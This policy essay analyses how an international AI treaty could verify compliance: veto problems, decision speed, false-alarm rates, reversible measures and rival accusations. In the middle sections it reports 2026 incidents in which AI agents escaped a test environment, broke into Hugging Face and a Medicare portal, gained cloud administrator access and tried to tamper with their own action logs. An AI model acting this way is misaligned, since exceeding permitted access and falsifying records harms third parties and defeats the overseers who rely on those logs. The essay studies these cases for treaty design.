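The United States and China are home to the leading AI developers, and each can veto sanctions against itself. If inspectors proved that an American company had trained a forbidden model with the US government's approval, the Security Council could meet and hear the Director-General, as it did with Grossi, but it could not order anyone to act. The same would be true if the violation took place in a smaller country that either power, or Russia, wanted to protect.

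The Council would be useful if all five permanent members wanted to stop Norland. The United States and China could stop selling it chips without the Council, but Norland might buy them through a third country that had not joined the AI treaty. A Council decision would oblige that country to stop the sales too.

A treaty could also copy snapback. When the Council endorsed the treaty, it would adopt a ban on supplying advanced chips to violators and suspend the ban for every state in good standing. A notice of violation would bring the ban into force for the accused state after 30 days, unless the Council voted to continue the suspension. If China were accused, it would need nine votes and no veto from the United States to avoid the ban. China could trigger the ban against the United States in the same way.

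Neither government is likely to accept this. In 2015 the permanent members agreed on a penalty for Iran, which had no veto, but here they would be agreeing to a penalty for themselves. Either government could also use a false accusation to cut off a competitor's chips. This would be harder if the technical secretariat had to make a finding before anyone could give notice, but that finding would then have direct legal consequences, and both governments would watch staff appointments closely. The more realistic version would exempt the permanent members. Other states would resent that, though many of them accept similar terms under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

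Even that version would need better drafting than Resolution 2231. It should specify who can give notice, whether a state in breach can do so, and who settles disputes about the procedure. It should have no expiry date, since the 2025 deadline forced the Europeans to use their power or lose it while Iran and the IAEA were still working out new inspections. The experts who monitor the ban should keep their mandate until the Council votes to end it.

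It would be safer still to keep those experts in the treaty body, where the veto doesn't apply. Under the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a Conference of all parties could resume an investigation that the Security Council had ended, as the OPCW's Conference did in 2018. The coalition agreement has no Conference, so its drafters would have to write the duty to identify violators into the treaty from the start, before the United States or China had a reason to veto it.

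## How fast decisions must be, and what a wrong one costs

One argument for letting technical staff decide is that AI moves too fast for votes, and Iran's case seems to support it. An exiled opposition group exposed two secret nuclear sites in Iran on 14 August 2002 (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*). The IAEA's Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, almost 42 months later.

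AI could change a great deal in that time. In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Using data from METR, a research non-profit, AISI estimated that the length of software tasks the best models can complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Length means the time a human expert would need, and a model has to succeed 80% of the time. At that rate, task length would double ten times in 42 months, a 1,024-fold increase. If the best models could handle 16-minute tasks when the Iranian sites came to light, they would have been handling tasks of about 273 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the time of the vote.

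### What the comparison leaves out

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. For its cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and two later models exceeded both trends. If the doubling time were eight months, tasks would become about 38 times longer over the same period, rather than 1,024 times. A seven-week task is far longer than any in AISI's cyber suite, where the longest takes an expert 12 hours.

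Task length also doesn't measure danger. AISI cautions that its results don't indicate when AI will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well it would do against defended real-world systems. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks might not affect anyone's safety, while a later doubling might let a model help a novice build a weapon. The danger also depends on who has the model and what safeguards it has. A treaty that limited training would presumably slow the doublings.

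Slow voting explains very little of Iran's 42 months. Britain, France and Germany submitted the draft resolution on 1 February 2006, and the Board adopted it three days later (IAEA, 2006). According to the *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006), members had put off the referral in September 2005, and again in November, to give diplomacy another chance. A faster procedure wouldn't have helped, because the governments wanted to wait.

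The length of the training run is a better yardstick for an AI treaty. War on the Rocks asks whether detection would come soon enough to be useful, which for Norland means before its 50-day run ends. Suppose inspectors are equally likely to discover the run on any of those days. If the council takes four days to vote, the limit for approving an inspection under the test-ban treaty, the run ends before the vote in 8% of cases. If it takes thirty days, the figure is 60%. A council with a strict deadline would therefore usually be fast enough, as long as its members were willing to act.

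### Two slow discoveries in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the peak of the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

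OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The delay after the attack also gave agents time to gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems on 19 July.

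The other case took much longer. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 55 days later. It notified the government 29 days after that, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed those 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". The notice went to a public inbox that officials checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

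The Australian response was faster, but still slow compared with a cyberattack. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that security staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the agency took the portal offline that evening. The responsible minister's advisers were first briefed two days later, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Officials therefore took an easily reversible precaution before any politician had considered the matter.

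The two incidents show that detection and reporting can take weeks even when a company has access to its own records. They can't show how long inspectors would need to find a data centre that Norland was hiding, or whether Norland would obey an order to stop, because no treaty applied, OpenAI had not intended the break-ins, and it was investigating its own systems. If inspectors had needed 84 days to learn of Norland's run, the run would already have been over for 34 days, and no voting rule would have let the body stop it.

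Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, which examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request, told Fortune that the agents had tried hard to tamper with the logs of their own actions. An honest developer could therefore unknowingly give false logs to inspectors who rely on them.

People who notice a problem can respond very quickly when they also control the machines. On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own evaluations had taken harmful actions on the internet, and it contained the incident within about an hour. An AI treaty could get some of this speed by requiring developers to report suspected incidents to an office that is staffed around the clock. Developers would have to report within, say, three days, even if they were still investigating, though earlier reports would include more mistakes.

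### How far to trust an alarm

Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 data centres, of which five are breaking the rules. Inspectors have a check that catches 90% of violators but also wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites. On average, it flags

0.90 × 5 + 0.02 × 995 = 4.5 + 19.9 ≈ 24 sites,

and only 4.5 of them, or about 18%, are violators. The check is fairly accurate, but there are so many innocent sites that its few mistakes outnumber its successes.

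Suppose inspectors run a second, independent check on the flagged sites, with the same error rates. It confirms 90% of the 4.5 violators, which leaves 4.05, and 2% of the 19.9 innocent sites, which leaves 0.4. About 91% of the sites that fail both checks are violators. But about one of the five violators now escapes in each round of checking, up from one in every two rounds with a single check.

This improvement depends on the checks failing for different reasons. In the table, the second check still catches 90% of violators, but it is more likely to repeat the first check's mistakes.

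| Chance that a wrongly flagged site fails again | Innocent sites failing both checks | Share of twice-flagged sites that are violators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (independent) | 0.4 | 91% |
| 20% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 10.0 | 29% |
| 100% | 19.9 | 17% |

In the last row, the second check makes things slightly worse, because it misses some violators and clears nobody.

The United States repeatedly overestimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests, which led to false charges that Moscow had violated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). The treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. Their early formulas were based on tests in Nevada, where the ground weakens these waves more than the rock at the main Soviet site does. More seismographs would not have fixed the overestimates,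 because the error was in the formulas.

An AI inspectorate could easily do the same. If Norland's building is serving a finished model to millions of users, its power meter and an infrared satellite image will both look suspicious, because they both detect heavy use of electricity. Records from the building's equipment suppliers would be a better second source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists such records, along with satellite images, open sources and inspections, as ways to find hidden data centres.

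The 18% also applies only to a routine check of all 1,000 sites. If inspectors already have other evidence suggesting a 10% chance of a violation at a particular site, the same alarm raises that chance to about 83%. Norland's undeclared building and missing chips would justify much more concern than a strange reading at a declared data centre.

### Measures that can be undone

Whether to act on one alarm depends on what a mistake would cost. If *p* is the chance that a flagged site is a violator, a measure does more good than harm on average when

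*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × harm to an innocent site.

After one routine alarm, with *p* at 18%, the harm prevented must be at least 4.4 times the harm of a mistake. After two independent alarms, it need only be a tenth of the harm of a mistake. A short pause might meet the higher threshold if the suspected run could produce a dangerous model, because waiting could let the run finish, and nobody could reliably recall the finished model.

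A verification body can learn more during a pause and lift it if a second check finds nothing, but it can't undo an airstrike. The most useful way to distinguish measures is therefore by how much of each one the body could reverse after discovering a mistake.

| Measure | What remains after a mistake | When to impose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order to preserve records | Very little | First alarm |
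| Pause of the suspected run | Lost time; training resumes from a saved copy | First alarm, for a few days |
| Seals on suspect chips | Lost use of the chips | First alarm, for a few days |
| Deletion of a model or destruction of chips | Permanent loss | Council vote |
| Trade sanctions | Lost customers and jobs, even after they end | Council vote |
| Military force | Deaths, destruction and perhaps a war | Council vote, and Security Council authorisation |

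A model can often be locked away instead of deleted. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and restricted access to it. Under a treaty, the inspectorate and the developer could each hold part of the decryption key, so neither could restart the model alone.

Sanctions can be hard to lift, as the embargo on Iraq was, even if they look reversible on paper. A pause could also last too long if ending it required a council vote, so it should end automatically unless the second check also finds a problem. In that case, the council would have to vote on what to do next. A second check of one data centre should usually take much less than the thirty days that the two draft AI treaties allow for emergency changes.

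The second check misses 10% of violators, so it would sometimes release a guilty site. Inspectors could reduce this risk by keeping a meter or camera at released sites for a few months after the pause ends. When the response is force, hitting an innocent site is the more important error. Even if only sites that had failed two independent checks were struck, about one strike in eleven would hit an innocent site.

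### The cost of a wrongful halt

Pausing a large data centre is expensive. If Norland could rent out its 71,000 chips for $2 an hour each (an invented but plausible price), stopping them all would cost about $3.4 million a day. If all 20 wrongly flagged sites were that large, a five-day pause would cost them about $340 million, and a thirty-day pause about $2 billion. Most sites would be smaller, and a pause that applied only to the suspected training run would let the chips do other work. The simplest way for inspectors to reduce the cost is to do the second check quickly.

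The staff should be careful about how often they order a pause. If a monthly check of about 1,000 sites wrongly flagged a different 2% each time, it would cause about 240 needless pauses a year. Governments would soon stop tolerating this, so either routine checks would need a much lower rate of false alarms, or the staff would need another reason for suspicion before ordering a pause.

Lost time is harder to compensate than lost rent. If AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.2 months still held, the length of tasks that competitors' models could complete would grow by about 18% during a thirty-day halt. A company might miss a product launch or lose an investor and never be able to prove how much the halt had cost it.

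The treaty could at least cover direct losses, such as wages and idle chips, from a fund that all parties pay into. The money shouldn't come from the inspectorate's operating budget, because staff might hesitate to order a pause if every mistake reduced that budget. A developer that caused the alarm by deleting its logs or failing to declare a site should get nothing.

### When a rival raises the alarm

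The calculation above assumes honest mistakes. But a government could send inspectors a misleading tip to delay a competitor, perhaps just before the competitor's model was due for release. Rivals can also sincerely suspect each other, be wrong, and take a long time to drop the suspicion.

On 16 August 1997, seismographs picked up a tremor in the Russian Arctic, and American officials suspected a secret nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya. The tremor had occurred about 130 kilometres from the test site, beneath the Kara Sea. The US government still took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). A panel of outside experts concluded that Russia had been conducting weapons-related experiments at the site around the same time, and those experiments probably made the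 tremor look more suspicious.

The technical staff had done much better. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* reports that an international monitoring centre in Virginia, using the same sensor network as the CIA, had placed the event at sea within about an hour. The seismologist Paul Richards complained that after the mistake "there was no effort to retract it". A commentary in Nature, *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), judged that the technical systems had performed very well and that the American agencies could have done better. This is one case, but it is a good reason not to let the accusing government decide when a suspicion has been resolved.

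Similar disputes continue. In February 2026, a senior US official made new accusations against China at the Conference on Disarmament, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests*. China had denied earlier American suggestions that it was secretly testing nuclear weapons. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* argues that governments making such charges should publish their evidence and accept independent scrutiny, and warns against allegations becoming a routine tool of rivalry.

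An AI treaty could require the staff to have some evidence of their own before they pause a run on another government's tip. That evidence should not come from the accuser's data, or a single forged customs record could support both the tip and the staff's check of it. The staff also should not be able to pause the same run again without new evidence, or a rival could stop it indefinitely with repeated complaints.

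Norland should be able to appeal to a small panel that neither it nor the accuser has chosen. The pause would stay in force during the appeal, but the panel would have to rule within a few days. If the panel found that Sundmark had knowingly supplied false evidence, Sundmark should repay the compensation fund. It should not have to pay for an honest mistake, because governments that feared having to pay would not report their suspicions. When inspectors clear a site, they should report this the same day to every party that received the alarm.
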